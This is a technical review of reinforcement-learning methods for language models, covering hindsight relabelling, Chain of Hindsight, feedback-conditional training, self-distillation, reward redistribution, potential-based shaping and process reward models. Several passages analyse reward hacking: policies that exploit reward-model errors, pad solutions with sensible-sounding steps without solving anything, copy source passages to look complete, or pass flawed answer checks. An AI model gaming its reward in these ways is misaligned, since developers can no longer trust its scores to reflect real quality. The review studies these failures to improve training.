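Most later methods still change the instruction but no longer ask for a wrong answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues, whose method is called HiR (distinct from HIR), keep only the requirements that a response met, so the new instruction is still one that a user might give. They report larger gains for initially weaker models, such as Llama-3.2-3B, and attribute this to turning failures into successes. According to the objection to HIR, these models should benefit least, but HiR's labels contain more information than "wrong".

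For robots, *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* infers the new instruction from a video. *AgentHER* and *Spinning Straw into Gold* use a second language model to work out what an agent achieved. *AgentHER* tells that model to write a plausible user request that the run completely fulfils, and not to reuse the original prompt.

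## Chain of Hindsight

In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2024) put a worse and a better response to the same request into a single text, each preceded by a phrase that marks its quality. They reason that people learn a great deal from comparisons, so a model that reads a poor answer just before a good one may learn how they differ. HIR instead shows the model each wrong answer on its own. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained HIR with an answer key, whereas Chain of Hindsight (CoH) learns from human preferences, as RLHF does.

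### From a comparison to a training text

Suppose people who read the post about the first date preferred the summary "First date tomorrow at the beach. Any tips?" to "I'm going on a date." CoH could turn this comparison into one continuous text:

| Part | Text | Does the model learn to predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Summarise this post, followed by the post | No |
| Feedback phrase | A bad summary is: | No |
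| Rejected summary | I'm going on a date. | Yes |
| Feedback phrase | A good summary is: | No |
| Preferred summary | First date tomorrow at the beach. Any tips? | Yes |

At test time, developers give the model a new post followed by "A good summary is:" and let it continue. They don't supply a bad summary first.

The feedback phrases come from templates, not from the judges. Some templates put the good response first, and others use wording such as "you are an unhelpful assistant". By default, Liu and colleagues' released code builds four kinds of text: the good response alone, the bad one alone, and the pair in each order. The good response alone matches the format used at test time.

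If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens of the whole text, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \log \pi(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for tokens in the responses and 0 for the rest. Developers supply the request and the phrases themselves, and Liu and colleagues say that training the model to predict them harms its writing at test time. The model still reads them, along with the rejected summary, when it predicts the preferred one. The paper also describes averaging the loss over only the last response in the text, which would make the first response pure context. On either description, the model practises writing bad responses, because some texts contain only a bad response or end with one.

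Preferred and rejected responses are often nearly identical, especially in Anthropic's dialogue data, so a model could predict the second by copying the first. To discourage this, CoH hides a random 0% to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. This limits copying only slightly, because even at 5%, a 40-token summary loses only about two tokens and the model can copy the rest.

Training also includes ordinary text of the kind used in pretraining, so that the model keeps its general abilities. Each update combined 512 feedback texts with 2,048 passages from the Pile, a large public text collection. Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, the loss term for this text only trains the model to keep predicting ordinary text well. This seems to have worked, since the average score on 22 standard language tasks was 40.6% before CoH and 40.95% after.

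### Hindsight without a new request

CoH keeps the original request and adds a phrase that describes how the response turned out, whereas hindsight relabelling for a robot replaces the original goal. The phrase "A bad summary is:" sets a goal that the bad summary meets, so the model can imitate that summary as a correct continuation. The phrase comes before the first token of the response, so the delay in human judgement matters little, as with Quark's score tokens.

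The phrase is still only a grade. It doesn't indicate that the rejected summary left out the beach, so the model has to infer that from the two summaries.

HIR alternates between sampling new responses and relabelling them, but CoH trains on a fixed collection of comparisons, many of them between responses that other models wrote. Each comparison already contains a response that somebody preferred. CoH therefore does not help a model find a first success on a problem it always fails, which was the main use of relabelling in robotics.

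### Summaries and dialogues

Liu and colleagues combined three sets of human comparisons: answers from the question-answering project WebGPT (19,578 pairs), Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, and Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries. They fine-tuned GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and models from the OPT family.

"Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback" compares CoH with PPO-based RLHF and three kinds of supervised fine-tuning. The simplest trains only on preferred responses. Conditional fine-tuning puts a feedback phrase before a single response, much as Quark and HIR do. The third kind adds an unlikelihood loss, which lowers the probability of tokens in rejected responses.

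In the summary evaluation, 75 people compared CoH's summaries with those of one alternative at a time, judging accuracy, coherence and coverage of the post. The table shows the average of the three results.

| Alternative | CoH better | Tie | Alternative better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | 57.5% | 22.6% | 19.9% |
| Preferred responses only | 44.0% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 42.3% | 28.2% | 29.6% |
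| Unlikelihood | 61.7% | 17.0% | 21.4% |
| RLHF | 45.3% | 24.0% | 30.8% |

The comparison with conditional fine-tuning is the most informative, because both methods train on bad responses and label them in words. CoH's lead of 12.7 points suggests that pairing worse responses with better ones helped. In a separate test, the team asked each model for a summary and then twice for a better one. The CoH model's summaries improved and the RLHF model's did not, but only the CoH model had been trained to follow a worse summary with a better one.

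CoH's 14.5-point lead over RLHF is harder to interpret. It is almost the same as the 15.8-point lead over imitating preferred responses, so PPO may have gained little over imitation here, although the team says it tuned PPO to get the best results it could. CoH's lead over RLHF was smallest on accuracy, at 6.9 points. On ROUGE, which automatically measures the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference, CoH came first, RLHF second and conditional fine-tuning a close third.

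People also preferred CoH's dialogues. To save money, Liu and colleagues made these by taking existing dialogues and replacing the model's turns with new ones, leaving the human turns unchanged. A person's next message could therefore be a reply to something the new model had never written. This tests single replies reasonably well, but not whether the model can guide a conversation.

### Practising poor responses

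One objection to CoH is that training on bad responses makes them more probable. As with HIR, what the model learns to write after the "bad" phrase could carry over to what it writes after the "good" one. Liu and colleagues reply that a model trained only on good responses has less opportunity to learn to recognise and correct errors.

The paper's results give this reply some support, since CoH beat imitation of preferred responses. Penalising bad responses directly with an unlikelihood loss did much worse, and CoH beat the resulting model by slightly more than it beat the model before fine-tuning. Most words in a rejected summary are sensible, and an unlikelihood loss lowers their probability too.

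Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons without asking for bad responses at all, and it also changes the model much more. Suppose a dataset compares summaries A and B many times, and people prefer A three times out of four. The phrase "A good summary is:" then comes before A three times as often as before B. A model that learns these data perfectly, and has no other summary in view, will write A three times as often. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the same preferences mean that A's score is higher by log 3. If the starting model writes both equally often, ideal DPO training with $\beta = 0.1$ makes A more probable than B by a factor of

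$$e^{(\log 3)/0.1} = 3^{10} = 59{,}049$$

Renjie Luo and colleagues' *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* generalises this link. Conditioning a model on positive feedback gives the policy that maximises the log-probability of receiving that feedback, minus a KL penalty of strength 1. Preference optimisation often uses a much weaker penalty. Ten exact rounds of conditioning, each starting from the last result, would produce the same factor of 59,049, but CoH trains on its fixed data only once. This is a reason to expect a smaller improvement from CoH than from DPO, although real training matches neither ideal exactly.

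### Written comments in place of grades

Luo and colleagues replaced the fixed phrases with comments on each response. They note that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" could both become a score of 0.8, even though the comments describe very different responses. Their feedback-conditional policy (FCP) takes a comment and a request, and learns to produce the response that received the comment. At test time, the developers supply the comment they want the response to receive.

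The researchers hope the model will combine what it learns from mixed comments. It may never have seen a response that is both correct and compact, but it has seen each quality separately. They compare this with image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after seeing bananas and surfers in different pictures.

In the first of two training stages, Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight answers to each problem, and GPT-5-nano commented on one correct and one incorrect answer. In the second, the model wrote new answers to problems prefixed with a favourable comment, GPT-5-nano commented on each one, and the model trained on the results. This stage follows the same loop as Quark, but uses sentences instead of score tokens. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

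| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Imitation of correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| FCP, first stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitation of correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| FCP, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

After the first stage, FCP was slightly behind imitation of correct answers, so the incorrect answers had not helped, even with comments attached. Havrilla and colleagues found a similar result with their "[GOOD]" and "[BAD]" labels. After the second stage, FCP roughly matched the best GRPO results. GRPO learned from numerical scores that GPT-5-nano gave alongside its comments, so both methods used feedback from the same model. The similar results show that a model can learn about as well from the comments as from the scores, but they don't show that the extra detail in the comments made it more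 accurate.

The first stage of FCP discarded every problem that the model got entirely right or entirely wrong. This requires checking the answers, although Luo and colleagues present FCP as needing no automatic checks or data filtering. It also left the comments untested on problems where all eight attempts failed, each in a different way, which is where they might have been most valuable.

The experiment directly tests the objection to CoH. After the first stage, the team gave the model different comments and measured its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It solved 68.5% with a wholly favourable comment and 17.1% with a wholly unfavourable one, while the original model solved 63.8%. Unlike Havrilla and colleagues' models, it had clearly learned to distinguish good answers from bad ones. Training on bad answers did not make its good answers worse, but it did not improve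 them either, since a model trained only to imitate correct answers reached 69.2%.

The model also learned associations that the comments didn't mention. After the unfavourable comment, which didn't mention code, 56% of its answers contained code, compared with 23% after the favourable one. A comment that praised an answer as correct and clear but mentioned superfluous code raised the share to 74% and lowered accuracy to 53.9%. Asking for one quality can therefore also produce other features of the answers that tended to receive that comment.

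Praise for brevity caused a different problem in the second stage. When the requested comment mentioned conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, GPT-5-nano praised them as concise, and training on that praise made the next answers even shorter. Removing comments about length stopped the answers from getting shorter.

Detailed comments helped modestly. In a separate comparison, the average mathematics score was 35.3% with comments in the style of a professional reviewer and 32.8% with vaguer comments in the style of an ordinary user. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds, and real users' comments might be less consistent.

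### The model as its own teacher

Feedback can also show a model what to change in a bad response, without relabelling that response as a good example of something else. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which uses feedback in this way. A model answers a question and receives feedback, such as an error message from a program. The same model, now given the feedback, acts as a teacher and recalculates the probability of each token in its answer. Training then moves the probabilities that the model produces without the feedback towards the teacher's.

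In one example, the request is for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$. The model writes one that includes $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher disagrees with the part of the code that sets the end of the range and accepts nearly everything else.

For question $x$, feedback $f$ and earlier tokens $y_{<t}$, the advantage of a possible next token $v$ is

$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

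If a token's probability falls from 0.60 before the feedback to 0.05 after it, its advantage is log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5. A token that goes from 0.90 to 0.88 has an advantage of only −0.02. GRPO would give both tokens the same advantage. SDPO also assigns advantages to likely tokens that the model did not choose, so it can indicate a correction as well as an error. This requires another pass over the existing answer but no extra sampling.

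CoH and FCP would make the faulty function more likely after an unfavourable comment. SDPO instead makes the faulty part of the function less likely after the ordinary request, and nobody has to add a special phrase at test time.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using Qwen3-8B. The model solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% with GRPO and 48.8% with SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Training appears to have used the same 131 problems as the final test, with half of the test cases held back. The scores therefore measure how well each method learned these problems more than how well it would do on new ones.

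To separate the effect of the feedback from that of token-level credit, the team averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, giving every token the same credit. This version still beat GRPO, so the feedback helped even without token-level credit. Restoring a separate advantage for each token improved the results further.

SDPO's score also depended on the type of feedback. In a shorter run, it scored 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% when the teacher was given a correct attempt at the same problem, and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered the score to 44.5%. When the team had the teacher write new answers, including the failed attempt raised the share of answers that produced the same output as before from 10% to 30%. Gumaan saw a similar effect when small models repeated tool calls right after being told that those calls had failed. CoH carries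 the same risk when it places a bad response before a good one.

SDPO can also work with right and wrong marks alone, provided that another attempt at the question succeeded and can serve as the feedback. Across four science subjects and a tool-use task, with two models, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%. One model's chemistry result, 80.0% against 56.7%, accounts for roughly 70% of SDPO's lead. Over the other nine comparisons, SDPO led by only one point on average, and GRPO won three of them. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's.

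Error messages are most useful when every attempt fails. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on programming problems that the original model solved within 64 tries less than 3% of the time, or fewer than about one success in 2,100 attempts. SDPO updated the model after each failure, where GRPO would learn nothing, and was as likely to find a solution as repeated sampling with three times as many attempts. This is the closest counterpart in text to hindsight experience replay for robots, although SDPO does not relabel the failed program as the right answer to another request.

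The method needs a model that can use feedback well. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Combining the two methods helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt larger ones. Training also broke down eventually if the teacher changed as fast as the student, so the team slowed the teacher's updates. Better models may still follow wrong feedback. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even mistaken ones.

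Token-by-token comparison with a teacher does not fully solve credit assignment either. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) shows that existing self-distillation methods do not guarantee that each update raises the reward, even if the teacher is better than the student on average. They can also miss the delayed effects of early tokens. For example, the teacher may assign a high probability to the first line of a program even though it makes a later error much more likely. The paper's alternative, DistIL, accounts for what follows each token and has a proof of steady improvement. It performed strongly on scientific reasoning, programming and hard mathematics problems.

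## Spreading the final score over the tokens

Developers can also leave the instruction as it is and change when the reward arrives. *Reward redistribution* divides the final score into smaller rewards and spreads them over the response. *RUDDER* (2018) developed the idea for delayed rewards in general, requiring the new rewards to have the same expected total as the original. Redistribution reduces the delay but doesn't help when rewards are rare, because if eight attempts at a problem all score zero, there is no reward to divide.

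### Attention-based credit

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by a team at the University of Cambridge, introduced attention-based credit (ABC). A reward model is usually a transformer, a network that processes each token by taking a weighted average of information from other tokens. These attention weights add up to 1. ABC takes the weights that the last layer uses when the reward model computes its score, and rescales them to cover only the response. If $\alpha_t$ is the weight on token $t$, that token's reward is

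$$r_t = \alpha_t\, r(x,y)$$

Suppose a model summarises the post about the first date as "First date tomorrow." and the reward model gives the summary 0.60.

| Token | Standard reward | Attention weight | ABC reward | ABC reward from this token on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| date | 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| tomorrow | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| . | 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
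| end marker | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The reward model calculates these weights anyway, so ABC adds almost no computation. It requires the policy and the reward model to split text into the same tokens. Developers can also spread out only part of the score and leave the rest at the end.

Much of the benefit of spreading the score may come from how PPO passes rewards back to earlier tokens. With an untrained critic and $\lambda = 0.95$, almost none of a final score reaches the first token of a 200-token response. If the score is instead split equally among the tokens, 10% of it reaches the first token. Spreading the score would therefore help even if the attention weights were a poor guide to which tokens mattered.

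Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score. If the summary had said "First date yesterday." and still scored 0.20, the false word would have earned a positive reward. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) learns the shares instead of taking them from attention, but its shares within each segment of text are also always positive.

### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to speed up learning can produce the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. The designer then adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle with a similar reward learned to ride in circles around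 its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back loses the 3 points that a step forward gained, so going back and forth loses 2 points in total, as it did originally.

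With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the extra rewards over a whole episode add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because all the potentials in between cancel. All responses to a prompt start from the same state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ changes their totals equally and cannot affect which is best. The potential of the final state can. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, imagines a choice between two endings. One pays 100 points and has a potential of 10, and the other pays nothing and has a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the shaped totals are 110 and 1,000, so the learner prefers the worthless ending. Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. This matters a great deal for text, where every finished response is a different final state.

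*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the other half of Ng and colleagues' theorem. Apart from rescaling the original reward, this is the only form of extra reward based on single moves that preserves the best policies in every environment.

The most useful potential would be the value function. For text, each token's shaped reward would then be its advantage, and the learner would no longer have to work out which tokens mattered. But this requires an accurate estimate of the final score at every token, which is also what a critic is trained to predict. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several algorithms that learn values, shaping produces the same updates as adding the potential to the initial value estimates. Shaping therefore helps these algorithms only by giving them a better starting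 estimate.

### Whether attention-based credit qualifies

The Cambridge team argue that ABC is potential-based. They define the potential of an unfinished response as the attention paid to its tokens so far, multiplied by the final score. In the example, "First date" has a potential of 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. However, the attention weights and the score both come from the finished response, so the same two words would have had a different potential if the model had continued them differently. Ng and colleagues' theorem requires a single potential for each state. The team's proof works if the policy always continues a given text in the same way, but in training the policy samples its continuations at random.

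The final potential is also the whole score, not zero. The simplest version of ABC adds the attention rewards to the final reward, so the total is twice the score. Doubling every score doesn't change which response scores highest, but it halves the relative strength of the KL penalty. The version used in the experiments subtracts the attention rewards from the final reward, so the total equals the original score.

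Spreading the score over the tokens doesn't change the best policy, because each response still receives the same total reward. This argument is simpler than the paper's proof, and it also covers the case where ABC spreads out the whole score, which the paper's appendix treats as an exception.

But the argument doesn't guarantee that PPO will move towards the best policy. PPO evaluates a token using only the rewards from that token onward, which assumes that the token can't affect earlier rewards. Under ABC it can, because a later token changes both the score and the attention given to earlier tokens.

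Suppose the model writes "soon" instead of "tomorrow". The less precise summary scores 0.50, and 80% of the attention falls on "soon" and the tokens after it. These tokens receive 0.40 in total, compared with 0.36 for "tomorrow" and the tokens after it. PPO would therefore favour "soon", even though it lowers the summary's score.

The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, but with ABC it can change which response PPO favours. If the reward model gave every response 1 point less, the two summaries would score −0.40 and −0.50. The rewards from the third token onward would be −0.24 for "tomorrow" and −0.40 for "soon", so PPO would switch to favouring "tomorrow". With a standard final reward or a true potential, subtracting a constant from every score cannot reverse a preference. How often ABC causes such reversals depends on how much attention shifts between similar responses, which the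 experiments did not measure.

### Results with attention-based credit

The Cambridge team compared ABC with standard PPO and with a method that divides the score equally among the tokens. GPT-2 wrote positive film reviews, GPT-J summarised Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answered requests from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The table shows the average reward during training.

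| Task | Standard PPO | Equal shares | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

ABC clearly helped with film reviews, where it needed fewer than half as many steps as standard PPO to reach PPO's best reward. On summaries, the difference was within the margin of error. On dialogue, spreading the reward equally over the tokens achieved 86% of ABC's gain without any information about which tokens mattered.

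ABC's dialogue responses won 69% of comparisons with standard PPO's in AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model compares responses. The test did not compare ABC with giving each token an equal share of the score, so it is unclear how much the attention weights contributed to this result.

The team also varied the length of the film reviews from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. Standard PPO became more likely to fail as the reviews got longer, although its successful runs did about as well as with short reviews. The methods that spread out the score, including splitting it equally, stayed stable. The team did not search widely for better PPO settings, and a $\lambda$ of 1, which passes the whole final score back to every token, might have prevented some of the failures.

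They suggest that ABC works by making the critic's task easier, since the critic's error fell sharply in the dialogue runs. Part of that fall requires no learning, because the critic has less left to predict once some of the score has been given out. If the score is split equally over the tokens, a critic that always predicts zero has about a third of the average squared error that it has with a single final reward.

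### Scoring the text so far

A true potential must depend only on the text so far. One way to get one is to score unfinished responses with the reward model and reward each new piece of text by the change in score. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) does this with Perspective, the toxicity detector that Lu and colleagues also used. If a sentence raises the text's toxicity from 0.1 to 0.6, its reward is −0.5. The rewards add up to the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity, so the best policy is the same as with a single final reward.

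In one experiment, GPT-2 Large was trained to continue prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The most toxic of four continuations per prompt had an average toxicity score of 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one final reward, and 0.081 after training with a reward after each sentence. Fluency also suffered less with the per-sentence rewards. The continuations had at most 48 tokens, so the gain was large even though the delay removed was short. The critic was smaller than the policy, which may have made frequent rewards more valuable.

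The only extra information came from querying the same detector once per sentence. A policy can still exploit anything the detector misses, just as it could with a single final reward. Toxicity also suits this method unusually well, because an insult is toxic as soon as it appears, whereas scores for an unfinished summary or answer can be erratic. If the scores were used as a true potential, such errors would not change which policy is best, but they could slow learning.

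*RED* (2024) applies the same principle to ordinary reward models. It reuses the reward model's output layer to compute a reward for each token, and its proof uses a potential that depends only on the current state.

### Shapley values

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the final score among pieces of the response, such as words, phrases or sentences. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. A piece's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding it, across every possible order of adding the pieces one at a time.

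Suppose a summary consists of "First date tomorrow" and the false detail "in the mountains". The reward model scores the first piece alone at 0.5, the second alone at −0.7, and both together at 0.2. Empty text counts as zero.

| Order | Credit for "First date tomorrow" | Credit for "in the mountains" |
|---|---|---|
| "First date tomorrow" joins first | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| "in the mountains" joins first | 0.9 | −0.7 |
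| Average | 0.7 | −0.5 |

The two credits add up to the score of 0.2, and the false detail gets a negative reward, which ABC could not have given it. Cao and colleagues criticise ABC for this limitation and for concentrating credit near the end of a response, in one example on the final full stop.

The extra information again comes from more queries to the reward model, now on texts with pieces missing, which SCAR replaces with blank spaces. A reward model trained on complete responses has not learned to score such texts, so the credits may partly reflect how the gaps affect its scores. Shapley values also depend on the whole response, so PPO can misjudge a token for the same reason as under ABC, even though the totals are equal.

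The number of queries doubles with each extra piece, and 20 pieces have about a million combinations. Cao and colleagues therefore group the pieces and test fewer combinations. With a 1-billion-parameter model, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours when each piece was a single token and 7 GPU hours when each piece was a phrase, and the rewards were similar. SCAR also needs a reward model that can score incomplete text, so it is poorly suited to tasks where the reward comes from a program that only checks the final answer.

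| Task | Standard PPO | Equal shares | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

These are average rewards on test prompts after training. SCAR came first on every task. In the Cambridge team's experiments, equal shares lowered the reward on film reviews and raised it on dialogue, but Cao and colleagues, who reused the team's code for both tasks, found the opposite. Although the two papers measured reward at different points, the disagreement still suggests that differences of about a point may be due more to the particular PPO setup than to how the score is divided.

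SCAR's gain on summaries is too large to dismiss in this way, but most of it may not reflect better summaries. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a summary that scores 2.75 points higher than another should be preferred 94% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to standard PPO's only 61% of the time. Gemini's preferences may have differed from those of the people whose choices trained the reward model. Another likely reason is that the policy learned to exploit errors in the reward model, which agreed with human choices only about 74% of the time. Learning faster from a flawed score also speeds up this exploitation, a risk that the Cambridge team acknowledge for ABC as well.

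### People who mark the errors

ABC and SCAR can only divide up a score the reward model has already produced. Wu and colleagues gathered new human judgements for a second experiment, in which T5-large answered questions using supplied passages. Annotators read one answer per question and marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, false or unverifiable facts, and missing information. They rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on which sentence or clause contained it.

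The team trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The first gives each clause +1 or −1, the second does the same for each sentence, and the third scores the completeness of the whole answer. PPO uses a weighted sum of their scores as the reward. For comparison, the same annotators ranked four answers to each question, and the team trained a standard reward model on these rankings.

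Both kinds of annotation took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question. The more detailed feedback was easier to learn from. The completeness model predicted held-out human comparisons 71% of the time, compared with 57% for the general preference model. But defining the error types and training a model for each took extra work.

Annotators preferred answers from the model trained on marked errors in 30.5% of comparisons and answers from the model trained on preferences in 24.5%, with the rest tied. Training on marked errors brought clearer gains on specific problems, especially factual mistakes. Rewards based on marked errors are both more frequent and more specific, so the comparison doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from better credit assignment.

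These rewards don't add up to an existing overall score, so the best policy depends on how developers define and weight them. Wu and colleagues showed this by removing one reward model at a time. Without the relevance model, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 as the policy copied large parts of the passages, which made its answers look complete. Without the factual model, the policy answered directly, without using the passages, and made things up. Even with all three models, raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened the average answer from 110 to 75. Each reward model limits how far the policy can exploit the others, but training doesn't penalise errors that none of them covers.

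### Rewards for reasoning steps

In mathematics, a natural unit for feedback is one step of a solution. A *process reward model* scores each step, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the result. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* points out that people's judgements of steps can reveal a mistake in the middle of a solution that still reaches the right answer.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained on step labels with those trained on outcomes by having each choose the best of 500 solutions to a problem. The models trained on step labels chose better at every amount of training data tested. The labels in this comparison came from a larger process reward model. Training a policy to earn high step scores has proved harder than using those scores to choose among finished solutions.

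Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked the correctness of individual steps. When they used this reward model to train Qwen2.5 models in the standard way, which adds up the rewards of all later steps, training collapsed almost immediately. In one incorrect solution, the first three steps only discussed how to approach the problem. They sounded sensible and received high scores, so their advantages were +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six steps that did the solving had negative advantages. The policy therefore learned to discuss problems without solving them. In other cases, it wrote only one step or none.

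To fix this, Cheng and colleagues judge a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score, and later steps receive zero, so adding sensible-sounding steps no longer raises the total. In practice they use a smooth approximation of this rule. With this method, all nine steps in the same solution had negative advantages, and the first wrong step received the largest penalty.

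With this change, training on step rewards alone matched training on verifiable rewards with about 30% as many training steps. The best model, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, used both kinds of reward, only 10% of them verifiable, and averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. The answer check was also flawed, because it passed some long, highly repetitive responses, and training on these could cause a collapse within five updates.

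Marking steps by hand is expensive, so other methods derive step scores from final answers. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Math-Shepherd scores each step from sampled continuations, much as VinePPO does, but uses the results to train a reward model. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution requires 80 continuations. *FreePRM* (2025) warns that such labels can be noisy and require a lot of computation.

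Some methods need no step labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a model only on whether whole solutions are right. The model's score is the log-ratio from direct preference optimisation, which can be split into a reward for each step. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the results, perhaps because both methods extract much the same information from the answer key. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a further development, PRIME, which keeps updating the step-scoring model on the policy's latest solutions and combines its rewards with the outcome reward. Regular updates should make it harder for the policy to exploit the errors of an outdated scoring model.

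Work from 2026 relies less on learned judgements of steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies can exploit systematic errors in process reward models, and uses a verifier to control when step-level supervision applies. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned model with a program that checks whether each step's inputs and outputs match a formal description. This needs no step labels, and plausible wording cannot make a step pass. However, the task must consist of operations with formal descriptions, and a step can have the right kind of output and still be the wrong step to take.

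*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) keeps the final checks and looks for the tokens each one concerns. It runs the response through the model twice, with and without the information behind a particular check, and compares the model's predictions at every token. The tokens where the predictions differ most receive most of that check's reward or penalty. In one example, penalties from running the output fell mainly on the columns it selected, while credit for correct formatting fell on the tags. Hübotter and colleagues similarly use feedback to find faulty tokens, and in both methods the extra information comes from what the check reveals.

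Step rewards can also help when every attempt fails, because the attempts may go wrong at different points. Whether they help depends on where the step scores come from. Math-Shepherd scores a step by whether continuations from it reach the right answer, so if none do, every step gets a zero. A reward model trained on easier problems may still give good steps higher scores, but the failed attempts can't confirm that those scores are right. Human markers and step-checking programs can tell a sound step from a faulty one without needing a successful attempt.

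## Rewriting failed tasks as successes, and collecting feedback after the consequences

Unlike dividing up a score, hindsight relabelling can help when every attempt at a task scores zero, provided that a program or a language model can write down a task that a failed attempt did fulfil. Researchers have applied this idea to instructions with many constraints and to agents that browse websites or operate apps. Others use "hindsight" to mean that raters judge a response only after seeing its consequences.

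### Deleting the constraints that a response missed

In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained models on about 17,000 instructions, each with at least five constraints. Their method, hindsight instruction replay (HiR), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes six responses to an instruction. Code or a judge model checks every constraint, and a response earns 1 if it meets them all and 0 otherwise.
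2. HiR selects two of the failed responses.
3. For each one, HiR deletes the missed constraints from the instruction and stores the response again with the shorter instruction and a reward of 1.
4. The model trains on the original and the rewritten examples together, with a clipped objective like PPO's but no critic.

Suppose the model is told to summarise the post about the first date under five constraints, and it writes "A 20-year-old man has a first date tomorrow. It's at the beach. Any tips?"

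| Constraint | Checked by | Met? | In the new instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one sentence | Code | No | No |
| Use fewer than 20 words | Code | Yes | Yes |
| Mention the beach | Code | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a formal tone | Judge model | No | No |
| End with a question mark | Code | Yes | Yes |

The new instruction is "Summarise this post. Use fewer than 20 words. Mention the beach. End with a question mark." HiR also keeps the original example with its reward of 0, so training makes the summary less likely after the full instruction and more likely after the shorter one. Because the two prompts differ only in the missed constraints, the model has to use those words to tell the examples apart. Hindsight instruction relabelling instead uses a request for a "wrong" answer, which doesn't specify what went wrong.

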